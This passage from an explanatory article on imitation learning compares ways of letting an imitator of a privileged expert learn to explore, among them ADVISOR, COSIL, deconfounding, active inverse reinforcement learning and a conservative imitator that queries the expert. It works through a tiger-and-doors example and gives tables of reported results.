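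Computing both plans before deployment also helps. If they agree, the spread of the prior doesn't matter for that choice. If they differ as much as they do for the designer who puts 1% on a k of -10, it is worth testing what a hint does to the robot, or asking the expert, to find out whether that 1% is justified.

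## Other ways to supply what the expert did not show

A designer who can test how a hint affects the robot, or ask the expert about it, has information that BIG never uses. In several other methods that rely on such information, the imitator may receive the true rewards during training, work out the context from experience, copy an expert who knows less, or ask the expert questions. In the tiger problem, each method succeeds only if it gives the imitator a reason to listen.

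### Rewards during training

Weihs and colleagues, who proved that cloning averages the expert's actions, also proposed a remedy called ADVISOR. The imitator practises in a simulator, where it receives the true rewards and can consult the expert in every state. It learns by minimising a mixture of two losses:

w × (imitation loss) + (1 - w) × (reinforcement learning loss)

The weight w varies from state to state. To set it, the program trains a second policy purely by imitation, using only what the imitator can observe. It then measures the KL divergence d between the expert's action probabilities and the second policy's. The weight is w = exp(-αd), where the designer chooses α.

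At the start of the tiger problem, the second policy gives each door a probability of one half, while the expert is certain. The distance between the two policies is log 2, or about 0.69. With α at 10, the weight on imitation is therefore about 0.001, and the imitator learns almost entirely from rewards. After three hints for the same door, the second policy opens that door with 99.5% probability. If the hints are right, the weight rises to about 0.95 and the imitator mostly copies the expert.

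Weihs and colleagues tested ADVISOR on the row of doors described earlier, where the imitator's best plan is to enter a code at the first door for a reward of 1. ADVISOR scored 1. Pure imitation scored -0.59, close to the -0.67 expected from averaging with four doors. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, the reward for a wrong code, and standard mixtures of the two, such as imitation followed by reinforcement learning, reached only -0.17. In another test, the imitator had to cross a grid with rivers of lava, and the expert gave random advice near the goal. ADVISOR scored 0.94 out of 1, and pure imitation scored 0.02.

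COSIL puts the comparison with the expert into the reward. Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, train the imitator to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ(R - αD)]

where R is the true reward at step t and D measures how far the imitator's action probabilities are from the expert's. The program raises α when the average D is above a target and lowers it when D is below.

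In effect, COSIL adds a penalty for exploring. If D is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any action, the imitator loses an extra α each time it listens for a hint, because the tiger expert never listens. With the true rewards, hints that are right 85% of the time and no discounting, the imitator still waits for a lead of three if α is below about 0.76. Between 7.3 and 58 it opens a door after one hint, and above 58 it opens one at once, as a clone would. Nguyen and colleagues find a good target for D by trying several values, since they can measure the true return. A designer who must state k without seeing any rewards can't tune it this way.

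Nguyen and colleagues tested COSIL on six simulated tasks, four times each. In one, a car has to reach a green flag at one end of a track, but it can find out which end only by first driving to a blue flag. In another, two blocks look identical but only one can be moved, and a robot has to push both to find out which one to pick up. COSIL did about as well as a version of ADVISOR in three tasks and considerably better in the other three, which Nguyen and colleagues argue have larger imitation gaps.

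*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives criteria that an expert has to meet before an imitator can learn its own best policy from advice alone, without rewards. The tiger expert can't meet them, because it never advises listening. For such cases the paper proposes ELF Distillation, which uses the environment's rewards as well as the expert's advice. It outperformed several strong alternatives in grid worlds and a 3D video game.

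If the imitator receives the true rewards from the simulator, it doesn't need a prior on k, because it gets the penalty every time it listens. It may not even need the expert. When Weihs and colleagues trained agents to find objects in simulated homes, reinforcement learning alone ended with a success rate of 31.6%, slightly above ADVISOR's 29.9%. ADVISOR learned faster, reaching 22.7% a tenth of the way through training, compared with 11.1% for reinforcement learning.

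A designer still has to write those rewards, including the -1 for a hint. This is easy when the task is to find an object in a home, because the simulator can check for success and count steps. For the fruit-picking robot, the designer would have to score every way of handling a fruit. With BIG, the designer specifies only the reward for exploring and the range of the rewards, and the method infers the rest from the recordings.

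In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) compare copying a privileged expert with plain reinforcement learning on simulated locomotion tasks. They note that copying needs less computation but has well-documented failure modes.

### Working out the context from experience

An imitator that remembers past events can sometimes infer the context from them, but cloning recorded sequences is an unreliable way to learn to do this. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out on 80% of plays and the other on 20%. The expert knows which is better and picks it 90% of the time, so in the recordings, a play on machine 1 is strong evidence that machine 1 is better. The imitator is guessing, so its own choice of machine 1 is not evidence that machine 1 is better.

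A policy fitted to the recordings treats both kinds of play alike. After one losing play on machine 1, the probability that machine 1 is the better machine is 20%, but the cloned policy acts as if it were 69%. After three losing plays in a row, the policy acts as if the probability were 92%, so the imitator favours machine 1 more strongly the more it loses there.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) credits Pedro Ortega and colleagues with showing in 2021 that hidden variables cause such "causal delusions". The remedy is to learn an *interventional* policy, in which the imitator treats its own actions as choices and learns only from how the environment responds. BIG updates its belief about θ by the same rule, since the update includes the probability of each outcome but not the probability that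 an expert would have chosen each action.

In 2022, Gokul Swamy and colleagues developed methods of this kind for a context that stays fixed throughout a game, as did Vuorio and colleagues. According to Shao and colleagues, these methods need an expert who answers questions during training, a simulator, or both. Vuorio used this approach, called deconfounding, in the control tasks mentioned earlier, where imitators learned to infer a hidden context.

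Shao and colleagues use only recordings. Their method also handles disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator can see. For example, an airline's experts set profit margins using what they know about the season, but fluctuating operating costs also move the recorded prices. If disturbances k steps apart are independent and simply add to the expert's action, they average to zero given what had happened k steps earlier. The program therefore looks for a policy π that satisfies

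E[aₜ - π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where aₜ is the recorded action and hₜ the history up to that point. The longer the disturbances last, the less the earlier history reveals about the present, and the harder it is to identify the policy.

This equation recovers the expert's average policy over all the contexts that fit the history. In the tiger problem, the expert never listens in either context, so the average probability of listening is zero, whatever the imitator has observed. By inferring the context, the imitator can learn how to use a hint it already has, but not to seek one out.

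Imitation with a memory is enough when the missing information arrives without any special effort. In Nguyen and colleagues' lunar lander task, the imitator can't see the lander's velocities, but imitation with a memory did quite well because a few recent positions and angles reveal them. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) gives a formal condition under which copying a fully informed expert works. Roughly, what the agent has already seen and done has to determine the current state.

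A robot that clears a path to an object in a crowded tray comes close to meeting this condition. Its camera sees the whole tray at the start, but its arm then blocks the view while pushing things aside. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained an imitator that had a memory and used a prediction of how the pushes should go, along with whatever the camera could still see. It succeeded in 90.7% of 511 simulated scenes, compared with 96.7% for an expert that always saw everything.

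Much of this success came from DAgger, a method in which the imitator acts during training and the expert labels the states it reaches. With the same number of labels, the success rate was 87.8% with DAgger and 66.7% when the imitator cloned the expert's own runs. On a real robot, the imitator took 67 seconds per retrieval and the expert took 193. The expert had to withdraw the arm about 17 times to see the tray, whereas the imitator could rely on its memory. The tiger imitator has nothing to remember before its first hint, so memory can't help it then, but a prior on k can.

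### An expert who has to search

Recordings can show an imitator how to explore if the expert lacks the same information. Weihs and colleagues varied how far the expert and the imitator could see in a grid where the agent searches for a goal. Imitators that cloned an expert with the same range of vision were nearly optimal, but even a small increase in the expert's range made the imitators much worse.

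In *Racing the Clock*, the informed expert and the expert that has to search room by room both try to find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as they can within a limited number of steps. The searching expert uses records of searches in other buildings to estimate what it will find in an unexplored room. The table gives the average percentage of objects found by each expert and by a vision-language model trained on that expert's demonstrations.

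| Step limit | Informed expert | Its imitator | Searching expert | Its imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 91.3 | 28.3 | 45.7 | 31.6 |
| 400 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 91.6 | 58.0 |
| 800 | 100.0 | 58.6 | 97.1 | 64.5 |
| 2000 | 100.0 | 65.5 | 98.0 | 72.7 |

The informed expert always did better than the searching one, but its imitator always did worse than the searching expert's imitator. Each imitator's score has a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference is clearest at 400 steps. The experts also planned differently, one over objects and the other over rooms. To isolate the effect of information, *Racing the Clock* suggests testing a room-level expert that knows what every room contains and an object-level expert that knows only the objects it has seen.

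Human experts can search too. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues hid some of the task's information from people demonstrating robotic manipulation and video games, so the demonstrators had to explore. Imitators generalised better when they copied these demonstrators. But a blindfolded demonstrator could get hurt among ledges, and the method can't be applied to demonstrations that already exist.

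If the expert is a program, the designer can adapt it to the imitator. Andrew Warrington and colleagues (2021) train the two together. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this requires an expert that the training program can modify. *Racing the Clock* cites more recent work by Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) and Li, Xie and Lu (2026) on bringing what the expert teaches closer to what the imitator can carry out.

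*Better than Your Teacher* (2024) trains language-model agents with an expert that sees the full state of the environment, reviews the imitator's action, and returns a reason and a better action. The prompt forbids the expert to reveal information that only it can see. In the tiger problem, an expert that obeyed this rule could only advise listening before the first hint, because recommending a door would give away the tiger's location. The rule is hard to enforce because a recommended action can reveal hidden information even when the stated reason doesn't.

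If an expert who has to search is available, it is the best replacement for a prior, because its recordings include both how it explores and when it stops. The designer doesn't need to choose a value for the penalty. But the imitator copies a trade-off that suits the expert. A slower robot that loses ten times as much reward per hint as the expert would listen too often if it copied the expert. With the right value of k, BIG's imitator would open a door after one hint.

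### Asking the expert

Active IRL lets the imitator choose which demonstrations to request. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) introduced ActiveVaR, which uses value at risk to estimate, for each candidate state, how much the imitator could lose by following its current policy instead of the best one. It asks the expert what to do in the state where this loss is largest, and stops when the loss is below a threshold in every state.

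The imitator can also show the expert a run of its own and ask which parts were good and which were bad. In a test on 8 × 8 grids, ActiveVaR needed 0.01 seconds to choose each run, while an earlier method called ARC needed 866 seconds. ARC learned more from each answer, but 14 minutes is too long to keep an expert waiting between questions.

Bajgar and colleagues used QVIRL's posterior to choose starting states, and the expert gave a short demonstration from each. On small grids, with up to 30 of these demonstrations, QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In a lunar lander task, starting states chosen with QVIRL worked much better than random ones. All 100 candidates in that task came from the expert's own runs, so no demonstration could start from a state that experts never visit.

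Adding the hint states to the candidates wouldn't solve the tiger problem. An informed expert who starts in T₁ opens the right door under every hint reward consistent with the ordinary recordings. Asking the expert for more actions therefore wouldn't show how large the penalty for listening is.

ActiveVaR could even stop too early if it computes losses as though the imitator knew θ. Opening the right door is then the best policy under every reward function that fits the recordings, so the loss is zero and the imitator appears ready. If ActiveVaR instead computes losses for an imitator that can't see θ, the loss may be large, but requesting more actions won't reduce it.

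The designer can learn more by asking about the imitator's own runs, because those runs can include listening. An expert who knows where the tiger is may mark every hint as a waste of time, so it is better to ask for a comparison, which Brown, Cui and Niekum mention in connection with other work. The designer could ask whether the expert would rather see the imitator listen 100 times and then find the gold, or open the tiger's door at once. If the expert prefers the 100 hints followed by the gold, the gap between gold and tiger is more than 100 times the penalty for a hint. If the expert prefers the tiger to 300 hints followed by the gold, the gap is less than 300 times the penalty.

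Those two answers determine the plan. If hints are right 85% of the time and there is no discounting, waiting for a lead of three is best whenever this ratio is between about 63 and 326. The expert doesn't have to put a number on any reward or pretend not to know where the tiger is. The answers also replace two of the designer's guesses in BIG, the mean of k and the penalty for failure, because the plan depends only on their ratio.

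An imitator can also ask the expert for help while it is working. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a 2021 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the expert. It underestimates each action's probability by using the lowest figure any of the models gives, and it asks the expert with the probability left over. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator picks the first with probability 0.6, picks the second with probability 0.1, and asks the expert with probability 0.3.

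Cohen and colleagues proved that events that would be unlikely with the expert in charge stay unlikely with this imitator, and that it soon asks the expert much less often. Their proof assumes that the true model of the expert has a positive prior probability. The number of questions the imitator needs is less clear. One commenter on the post constructed a case with N models in which it has to ask about all N decisions, because each could be the one where following any wrong model would lead to the same catastrophe.

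The guarantee assumes that the imitator observes everything the expert acts on, so it doesn't cover an imitation gap. In the tiger problem, every good model of the expert, given only what the imitator observes, opens each door half the time. The imitator queries the expert only when it is unsure what the expert would do on average. Once the models agree on that, it stops querying and picks a door at random, even though it still doesn't know where the tiger is.

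A live expert could still help if the planner treated a question as another kind of hint. Asking where the tiger is would always give the right answer, so without discounting, asking is better than listening if it reduces the reward by less than about 4.8. The designer would have to specify the penalty for interrupting the expert, which is probably easier to estimate than the penalty for a hint.

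### What each method needs

The table compares what each method needs and whether it would make the tiger imitator listen when it should. "Live expert" means a person or program that can respond to what the imitator does.

| Method | True rewards | Simulator | Live expert | Stated prior | Learns to listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | No | Yes | No | On rewards and the penalty for exploring | Yes, if the prior and the reward bounds are roughly right |
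| ADVISOR | Yes | Yes | In training, though one variant uses recordings | No | Yes |
| COSIL | Yes | Yes | In training | No | Yes, if α stays small |
| ELF Distillation | Yes | Yes | In training | No | Yes |
| Deconfounding with a fixed context | No | One or both of these | One or both of these | No | No |
| Deconfounding by Shao and colleagues | No | No | No | No, but a limit on how long disturbances last | No |
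| Copying an expert who has to search | No | Only if the expert is a program | No, but new recordings | No | Yes |
| Active IRL that asks for actions | No | Yes, or a model of the environment | In training | On rewards, often uniform | No |
| Active IRL that asks for comparisons | No | Yes, or a model of the environment | In training | On rewards | Yes, if the comparisons include listening |
| Conservative imitator | No | No | While it works | On models of the expert | No |
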